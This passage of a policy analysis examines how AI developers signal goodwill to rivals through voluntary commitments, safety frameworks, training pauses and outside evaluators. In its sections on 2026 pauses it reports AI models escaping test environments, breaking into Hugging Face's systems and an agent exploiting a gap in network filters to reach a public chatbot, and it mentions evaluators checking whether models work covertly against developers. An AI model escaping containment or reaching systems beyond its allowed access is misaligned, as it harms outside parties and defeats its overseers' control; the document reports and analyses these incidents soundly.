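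Suppose the second company suspects a stunt and treats the act as only 1.5 times as likely from a friendly competitor as from an unfriendly one. It then puts the chance that its competitor is friendly at 27 percent, and the gap between the two companies' estimates grows to 65 points. The gesture changes neither company's conduct, because the first already trusted its competitor enough to cooperate and the second still doesn't.

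The second company isn't necessarily irrational, since 1.5 is the right number if hostile companies often stage such displays, so polarization alone doesn't prove bias. Either way, the sender's costly signal failed to persuade the audience that most needed persuading.

Asking a suspicious side to imagine the other's position may not reassure it. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tried this with members of the public in China and the United States. It changed which policies people preferred, often in favour of escalation. Someone who sincerely imagines a rival's point of view may conclude that the rival is frightened and therefore dangerous.

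### Decisions by committee

Companies rarely leave such judgments to one person. A chief executive, a board, lawyers and the heads of research and policy may all review a rival's offer. They might catch each other's mistakes, but the evidence for this is mixed.

*Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) compared how individuals and small groups judged an adversary's resolve. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals did and changed them less in response to new information. First impressions may matter more in a group than any later signal, costly or not. If this carries over to goodwill, a developer with a bad reputation among a rival's leaders would find it hard to repair that reputation with a single costly gesture.

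Groups also don't seem to correct for reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. In three large experiments for *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and three co-authors found that groups were as prone to this and similar biases as individuals. Giving the group a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones.

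In a bluffing game, teams of five were more likely than individuals to make the best choice given how their opponents actually behaved (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel 2025, *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*). One side privately knew whether it was strong or weak and decided whether to fight, and the other side then decided whether to fight back. Teams voted either by majority or under a rule that they would fight unless everyone voted against it.

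Even so, the results of their games were no closer to the standard theory's predictions, and across the experiment those predictions fitted the data worse than a model in which weak senders and receivers decided by tossing a coin. The voting rule also changed the results significantly. A rival whose board must unanimously approve a slowdown might therefore respond to the same signal differently than a rival whose chief executive can decide alone.

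### From states to competitors

None of these experiments had executives judge a real competitor, though some older ones came closer by presenting the players as firms. Kim and colleagues describe work by Cooper and Kagel (2009) on limit pricing, in which an established firm sets its price or output knowing that a possible entrant may infer its costs from the choice. Teams of two played more strategically than individuals and learned more across different versions of the game. That gives some reason to expect a company's analysts to read signals better with practice. But the signal in that game concerns how tough a competitor the firm would be, not the goodwill that a developer would need to judge.

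The lack of executives may be less serious than it seems. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer analyzed 162 pairs of experimental treatments on political elites and the general public, and found that political scientists had overstated the differences between the two groups. Executives may also resemble ordinary people. But they have sources of information that the participants lacked, such as former colleagues at the rival firm, and their own money and careers depend on judging the rival correctly.

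The simplicity of the scenarios is a larger concern. Quek left out the countries' names, histories and relative strength to isolate the effect of the cost. Brutger, Kertzer, Renshon and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, found that adding context to an experiment tends to weaken its effects. A real developer's gesture comes with much more context, such as the company's lobbying, hiring and last product launch, so even the modest effects in the table may be larger than a real gesture would produce.

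Pure sunk costs may also be rare outside the laboratory. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. States usually prefer to spend the money on something that improves their chances in a war or pays some of its costs in advance. Developers are tempted to do the same, but spending that improves a company's chances in the race could easily worry a rival it wants to reassure.

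## Promises that cost something only when broken

A developer that does not want to give anything up in advance can instead bind itself with a promise. Most of the safety commitments that frontier developers have signed since 2023 take this form. What a rival can learn from them depends on whether anyone would notice a breach and how much the developer would lose from it.

### When a signature reveals the type

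The derivation here is illustrative. Suppose a hostile developer is considering a promise not to do something profitable, such as releasing models without thorough tests. Let B be its gain from being believed, g its gain from doing what the promise forbids, p the chance that someone detects a breach, and L its loss if that happens. It has three options:

- refuse to sign and carry on, for a payoff of g;
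- sign and break the promise, for B + g − pL;
- sign and keep the promise, for B.

For the hostile developer, signing and then cheating is better than refusing if B is greater than pL, and signing and complying is better than refusing if B is greater than g. The developer therefore signs whenever B exceeds the smaller of pL and g. Once it has signed, it complies if pL is greater than g and cheats otherwise.

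A friendly developer makes the same calculation with a smaller g, because it gains less from cutting corners to beat its rival. So the promise distinguishes friendly developers from hostile ones only if B is greater than the friendly developer's g but less than both pL and the hostile developer's g.

Suppose that being believed is worth $500 million to either type, that getting caught costs $1 billion, and that a friendly developer would gain only $100 million by cheating. The friendly developer then signs and complies in all three cases below. The hostile developer's payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

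| Promise | Gain from breaking it (g) | Chance of detection (p) | Refuse | Sign and break | Sign and keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to keep, poorly checked | 400 | 0.2 | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| Easy to keep, well checked | 400 | 0.6 | 400 | 300 | 500 |
| Hard to keep, well checked | 900 | 0.6 | 900 | 800 | 500 |

The hostile developer signs the first promise and breaks it, signs the second and keeps it, and refuses to sign the third. Only a signature on the third lets a rival tell which type of developer it is dealing with. The second promise is still useful because it stops a developer that would have cut corners from doing so, but a heavier penalty for breaking it would not help a rival tell the types apart. Even if getting caught cost $10 billion, the hostile developer would sign and comply, because being believed is worth more to it than the $400 million it gives up by complying.

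A clean record can later provide some evidence that a developer is friendly. Under the first promise, a hostile developer escapes detection 80 percent of the time, so a period without a scandal is 1.25 times as likely from a friendly developer as from a hostile one. A rival that initially saw a 30 percent chance that the developer was friendly should raise its estimate to 35 percent after one such period. It would need six such periods in total, each with an independent chance of detection, to pass the 57 percent at which cooperation made sense in the earlier race example. Under the second promise, a clean record gives no evidence of friendliness, because both types comply.

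Many developers can also escape their promises in a fourth way, by rewriting them. Let A be the loss a developer suffers from criticism when it amends a promise. A hostile developer can sign, benefit from being believed, amend the text and then do what the promise used to forbid, for a payoff of B + g − A. When A is small, both types of developer will therefore make the promise, however good the checks are.

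### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous capabilities, to share information about risks, to report publicly on their models, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

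The White House created no means of monitoring these promises and set no penalties for breaking them. A breach could become public through a leak or a company's own publications, and the likely consequence was bad publicity.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the 16 signatories had done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and searched material the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

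The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Meta scored 67 percent, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. Wang and colleagues gave the average for that area as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. Only the lower figure is possible, because none of the other five companies scored above 67 percent.

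A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defenses against theft secret. The scores are therefore better evidence about p than about the companies' intentions. If a research team with a rubric and hundreds of documents can't tell whether a company has kept a promise, the company is unlikely to suffer much for breaking it.

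The companies did best where compliance already suited them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues noted the market rewards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The July 2023 signatories scored an average of 69 percent, and the September group 45 percent. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues suspected that its existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the first group's high scores don't show that signing changed their behavior, and signing required little of them.

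### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Twenty companies eventually signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

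Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, so p is close to 1 for this promise. Yet eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one by late 2025. Since writing such a document isn't very expensive for these companies, their failure to do so suggests that L was close to zero. Signing also required little extra from some of the companies that did comply. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

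The promise not to develop a model is far more demanding, but only the company can readily tell whether it has broken that promise. The company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median framework scored 18 percent. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have promised more than they did.

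Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than conduct, so a company with a thin framework may still be careful in practice. But the gaps they found make it hard to show that a company broke a promise. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing pauses in development. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A developer with such a framework can release almost any model and still claim, perhaps sincerely, that it kept its promises.

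### The White House Accord of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is more specific about how companies should be organized. Under the accord, Mascellino reported, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether those controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The controls should keep models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

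The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies agreed to a timetable with the federal task force on AI, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out as follows:

| Deadline | What each company undertook |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
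| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, sitting as a board committee, to check that the company is complying |

The dates make some breaches much easier to detect. If a company has not named an auditor by January, journalists and competitors can ask why. But hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer very little, so g is small, and a hostile company would sign and comply just as a friendly one would. Six announcements made on time will therefore give a rival almost no evidence of whether the company is hostile.

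The auditors may improve conduct if they find faults and the companies fix them. However, Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline, and under the accord they report to a committee of the company's own board. A rival would learn more from a critical audit that a company published in full than from the auditor's appointment.

Outsiders would find it even harder to detect a breach of the controls themselves. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. But outsiders depend heavily on companies to disclose such cases honestly, and a hostile company has the most reason to stay silent. Staff and reporters can also reveal breaches. On the day of the signing, Basu recounted, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside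 systems.

The consequences of a breach are also uncertain. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. But the task force has powerful leaders, whom Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that can act against companies for deceiving consumers. The task force has also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). A company might reasonably fear losing the administration's favor, which could hurt it more than a fine. But that penalty would depend on politics as much as on the breach, and a company on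 good terms with the White House might expect to escape it.

### Escape clauses

A developer that promises restraint regardless of what its rivals do may fall behind a careless competitor. Several frameworks therefore let a company relax its safeguards if others have weaker ones.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

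Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta's threshold has a similar effect. It applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, which Meta's model would no longer do once a rival had released a model with the same dangerous ability.

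The wording matters because one developer's use of such a clause can give another a reason to use its own. Suppose one developer rates its safeguards at 8 out of 10, and a competitor releases a model with safeguards at 5. If the first developer's clause allows slightly more risk than the competitor is taking, the first might lower its safeguards to 4.5. The competitor could then cite this to justify lowering its own to 4. Under OpenAI's last condition, the first developer would have to stay above 5, and if the competitor had made the same promise, it would have no excuse to go lower. But this works only if the companies can compare their safeguards, and each would be judging its own.

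A developer can include an escape clause in good faith. In the earlier race example, the developer with enmity of 0.6 keeps to safe practice only if its rival does, and an escape clause lets a developer like this make a promise it can keep. But the clause also gives an excuse to the developer with enmity of 0.8, which needs only that to cut safety. The two behave differently when their rivals are careful, so a rival trying to tell which kind it faces should look at what the developer does then.

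### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain one of the firmest promises in the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Even then, a provision quoted by Stelling and colleagues allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

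On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which the company says it can't commit to alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) justified the change by saying that tests had often failed to show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that federal action on safety had been slow, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

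Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, retains some commitments that depend on competitors. The two strongest concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
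- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

Third, if a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delaying for it.

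The commitment to delay when in the lead reveals less, because a developer gives up least by holding back when its lead is comfortable. The commitment to match careful competitors reveals more about hostility, because a hostile developer would want to exploit their caution. But Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and the policy acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worried Armstrong and colleagues most. The policy says only that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

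The rewrite shows how easily a developer can amend its promise. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board. No competitor or regulator has to agree. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might do so if others made no similar commitments, although readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. A rival that read the whole policy should therefore have given the original pledge less weight than its headline suggested.

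The rewrite isn't necessarily evidence of hostility. A company that planned to cheat could have kept the old promise and interpreted it loosely. Anthropic gave up a flattering claim and published its reasons. Stelling and colleagues contrasted this with less well explained changes elsewhere. Between February and August 2025, for instance, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Open revision is some evidence of honesty, but an honest company can still have high enmity.

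### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The strongest promise of low enmity by any frontier developer is probably in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

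The race model shows how hard this promise would be to keep. Suppose OpenAI has a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leader if it keeps racing, and both then run at a safety level of 0.8. Its expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.64e, where e is its enmity. If it helps instead, the leader wins for certain with a safety level of 0.95, and OpenAI's payoff is 0.95 × (1 − e). Helping is better only if e is below about 0.48. The earlier developer with enmity of 0.6, which would keep to safe practice alongside a careful rival, would go on racing here. These numbers are invented, but a company would have to care much less about winning to keep this promise than to cooperate on safety in the ordinary way.

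A hostile company would therefore stand to gain a lot by breaking its promise, and whether it would refuse to make one depends on pL. The Charter is weak on this point because OpenAI would judge whether the other project shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to success, so it could nearly always explain why the condition had not been met. If outsiders had only a 10 percent chance of establishing a breach, and being believed was worth $500 million, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $5 billion to deter a hostile company from making the promise. The breach would also come late in the race, when a damaged reputation might matter little to a company that still hoped to win.

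OpenAI would give up far more by keeping its pledge now than it would have in 2018. Basu cited reports in September 2026 that it was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and investors at that valuation expect the company to compete. It is unclear whether OpenAI would still consider itself bound. A competitor deciding how much to invest in safety would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help, though the pledge remains good evidence of how OpenAI wanted to be seen in 2018.

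### How promises can become rules

The best defense of these promises is that they can change what companies do, even if outsiders learn little about the companies from them. Anthropic said its policy pushed it to develop better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own 2023 policy. The Seoul commitments then spread the practice to more companies, and lawmakers later made parts of it mandatory.

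California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which it must supply a framework to regulators. Vague promises may have made these laws easier to write, because legislators could point to something companies had already agreed to do. Anthropic's account of its own influence is naturally favorable, and nobody can say what the laws would have contained without the promises. But the promises came before the laws, which is consistent with Anthropic's account.

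Law can raise both p and L, but so far not by much. Stelling and colleagues reported that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. In the earlier example, delaying a model cost a developer $400 million in lost sales. Even if detection were certain, a single fine would be at most 1/400 of what the developer saved by breaking a promise to delay. The embarrassment of an official finding might hurt it more than the fine. Such penalties also give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate.

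Making publication a legal duty also removes whatever information it conveyed when it was voluntary. Few companies had anything like Anthropic's policy when it was published in 2023, but a developer that publishes a framework today may be doing so only because the law requires it.

The opposite worry is that a promise can take the place of a rule. Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment may give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The 2026 accord could lead to rules or replace them. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and the signatories, several of which lobby on such laws, accepted that wording. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu read this as treating the job as done.

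## Costs paid at the time: delay, pauses and outside inspectors

A developer can give something up immediately, rather than promise restraint, by holding back a finished model, stopping a training run or letting outsiders examine its work. Its rivals then don't have to guess whether it will keep its word. They still have to work out whether a hostile company would have made the same sacrifice, perhaps for reasons that had nothing to do with them.

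### The delayed release of Claude

In October 2023, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, the brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner that applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI. The brief was mainly for policymakers, but one of its three case studies compared how Anthropic and OpenAI released large language models.

Anthropic finished training a first version of its model Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, saying that it wanted to do more safety testing and avoid starting a race. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Decoding Intentions* argues that this launch spurred "frantic corner-cutting" elsewhere, and that Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up revenue to avoid such corner-cutting. It classes the lost revenue as an installment cost, presumably because the loss grew for as long as Anthropic waited.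 It also argues that the ChatGPT launch overshadowed the frank account of GPT-4's risks that OpenAI published four months later.

Anthropic could not recover the months in which ChatGPT became the product that most people associated with AI. But the strength of a signal depends on the cost the sender expects when it decides, and in the summer of 2022 nobody knew what a chatbot would earn. Even OpenAI, which released ChatGPT as a "research preview", did not foresee its success. A hostile company might also have held Claude back that summer, because it thought the product was unfinished or the market was small. By December 2022 it was obvious that waiting would be costly, but the race had started, so waiting could no longer prevent it. Rivals also could not learn anything from the delay until Anthropic told them about it.

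The case also doesn't fit well with CSET's own definition, under which the sender of a costly signal suffers a loss if it backs down. That definition describes a broken promise, and Anthropic had made no public promise to wait, so it would have suffered no such loss by releasing Claude early. The delay is some evidence of Anthropic's priorities in 2022, but it was more a behavior that outsiders later discovered than a message to a competitor.

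The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, giving up sales at least for a time. But a developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it for its own research, so the delay need not slow its progress towards the next one and would do little to reassure a rival worried about losing the race. Even a hostile company would hesitate to sell a powerful hacking tool to everyone, since it might share the blame for the damage.

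### The quarrel between Altman and Toner

Toner was on OpenAI's board when *Decoding Intentions* came out. Altman objected that she had criticized OpenAI's approach to safety while praising a competitor's. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Altman had told colleagues the paper was dangerous for OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, because any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Senior figures at the company discussed whether she should leave the board.

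On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. She later said that after the paper appeared, Altman had misled other directors to try to push her out. The paper was at most one cause of the dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a wider loss of trust between Altman and the board.

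Altman's complaint is evidence that regulators can be an audience for a signal. He worried about how a regulator would read the comparison, not about whether it would make Anthropic more or less friendly. CSET had warned that not all signals are intentional, and the quarrel is an example, because Altman saw a few pages on signaling theory as a statement by an OpenAI director against OpenAI.

### OpenAI's training pauses

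A developer that pauses training loses research time, which matters most to a competitor in a race. OpenAI paused twice in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, describes the company's response to both. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI halted research work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement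 learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as whatever it monitors, for as long as the monitoring continues. The company cannot recover the weeks it lost, but it gained safer test environments, which are useful whatever its rivals think.

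The second pause came after a smaller incident. On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company acknowledged that in its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

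OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected run and to begin a new one with more measures against such behavior, the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The computing power already used on the affected run was a sunk cost. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services carried on as normal, according to the same article, so the company kept its income.

A hostile developer would probably have paused in both cases. Suppose that a pause costs a friendly developer $200 million, and that another escape would cost it $3 billion in damages, lost customers and new restrictions. If carrying on involves a 10 percent chance of an escape, the expected loss is $300 million, so the developer pauses. A hostile developer hates falling behind, so suppose a pause costs it $250 million. That is still less than $300 million, so it pauses too. The friendly developer would pause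 and the hostile one carry on only if the chance of an escape were between about 6.7 and 8.3 percent, and a company that has just had a serious incident is unlikely to be in such a narrow range. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI feared another accident, but very weak evidence of goodwill towards Anthropic or Google.

OpenAI had other reasons to pause. In the week before the August announcement, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report carried by Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Freedman still considered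 the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Toner, who had left the board long before, called it a positive sign and argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than waiting for a fixed period.

### Whether rivals paused in return

There is no public record of a rival pausing because OpenAI had. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. About two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to The Signal (2026), a daily newsletter on AI. Within hours, OpenAI set out its own plans for giving vetted users access to Astra.

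Anthropic stopped some training that summer after incidents involving its own models. It searched the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got into real systems. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and restarted most of the training under an automated monitor, The Signal reported. It also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

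A rival could learn more from Anthropic's disclosure of these cases than from the pause that followed. Two of the affected companies had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, so a developer that wanted to hide its accidents could have kept quiet, at least for a while. The disclosure is therefore evidence that Anthropic is honest about its failures, but not that its enmity is low.

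Anthropic's refusal to match OpenAI's pause does not show hostility either. OpenAI had stopped to fix faults in its own systems, and it did not offer in its announcement to wait longer if others waited too. Even a friendly competitor would have had no reason to stop if it believed its own systems were sound. A better test would be a pause that a developer takes because of a shared danger while its own systems are working well.

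### Letting inspectors in

After the summer's incidents, both companies agreed to give outside evaluators more access. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which an evaluator can't check by testing only the model.

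Inspection of this kind is an installment cost. For as long as the arrangement lasts, the developer has to give inspectors desks, computers and staff time, risk leaks of its methods, and put up with unwelcome findings.

Anthropic moved first. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development, in which he committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. The six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to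 redact certain sensitive material but cannot veto publication.

Altman had promised the same kind of access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, instead announced narrower agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo Research is to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
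- METR is to examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, is to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar problems.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The published terms differ widely. The table draws on Anthropic's announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

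| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, plus some researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some but has no veto | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
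| Other limits on publication | None announced | Remarks by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Several critics thought that OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work, that assessors could ask to speak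 to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them.

Mowshowitz agreed that the program broke Altman's pledge but still welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do this much. He was least impressed by the Goodfire agreement, which he thought looked like contract work. But he mentioned a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, which is evidence against the suspicion that Goodfire's staff care only about money.

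Delaying publication is also a concession to the developer. Principles that OpenAI published in September would give a developer time to fix problems before assessors made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). There is good reason for the delay when a finding would help an attacker, but a report that arrives after the repair is less useful to a rival trying to judge the developer's present conduct.

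### What a rival can learn from inspection

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Because all four agreed, a rival could not have learned from their participation which of them was friendliest. Deeper and longer access might reveal this, because it threatens a careless developer more than a careful one.

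An example with invented numbers shows how much an inspection's length and scope matter. Suppose again that being believed is worth $500 million, and that inspectors cost any developer $5 million a month. A hostile developer has been cutting corners. Inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering this, which would cost the developer $700 million. It would accept a four-month inspection, at an expected cost of about $261 million, but refuse a year-long one, at about $562 million. A friendly developer would accept the year-long inspection because it would pay only $60 million. If a narrower scope cut the monthly chance of discovery to 2 percent, the hostile developer would also accept a year-long inspection, at an expected cost of about $211 million.

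By this reasoning, a six-week pilot with selected documents is weak evidence about OpenAI. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which may be stronger evidence. The hostile developer in the example could also agree to a year of inspection and cancel after four months, so a rival should watch whether a company renews the inspection after a critical report, and on what terms.

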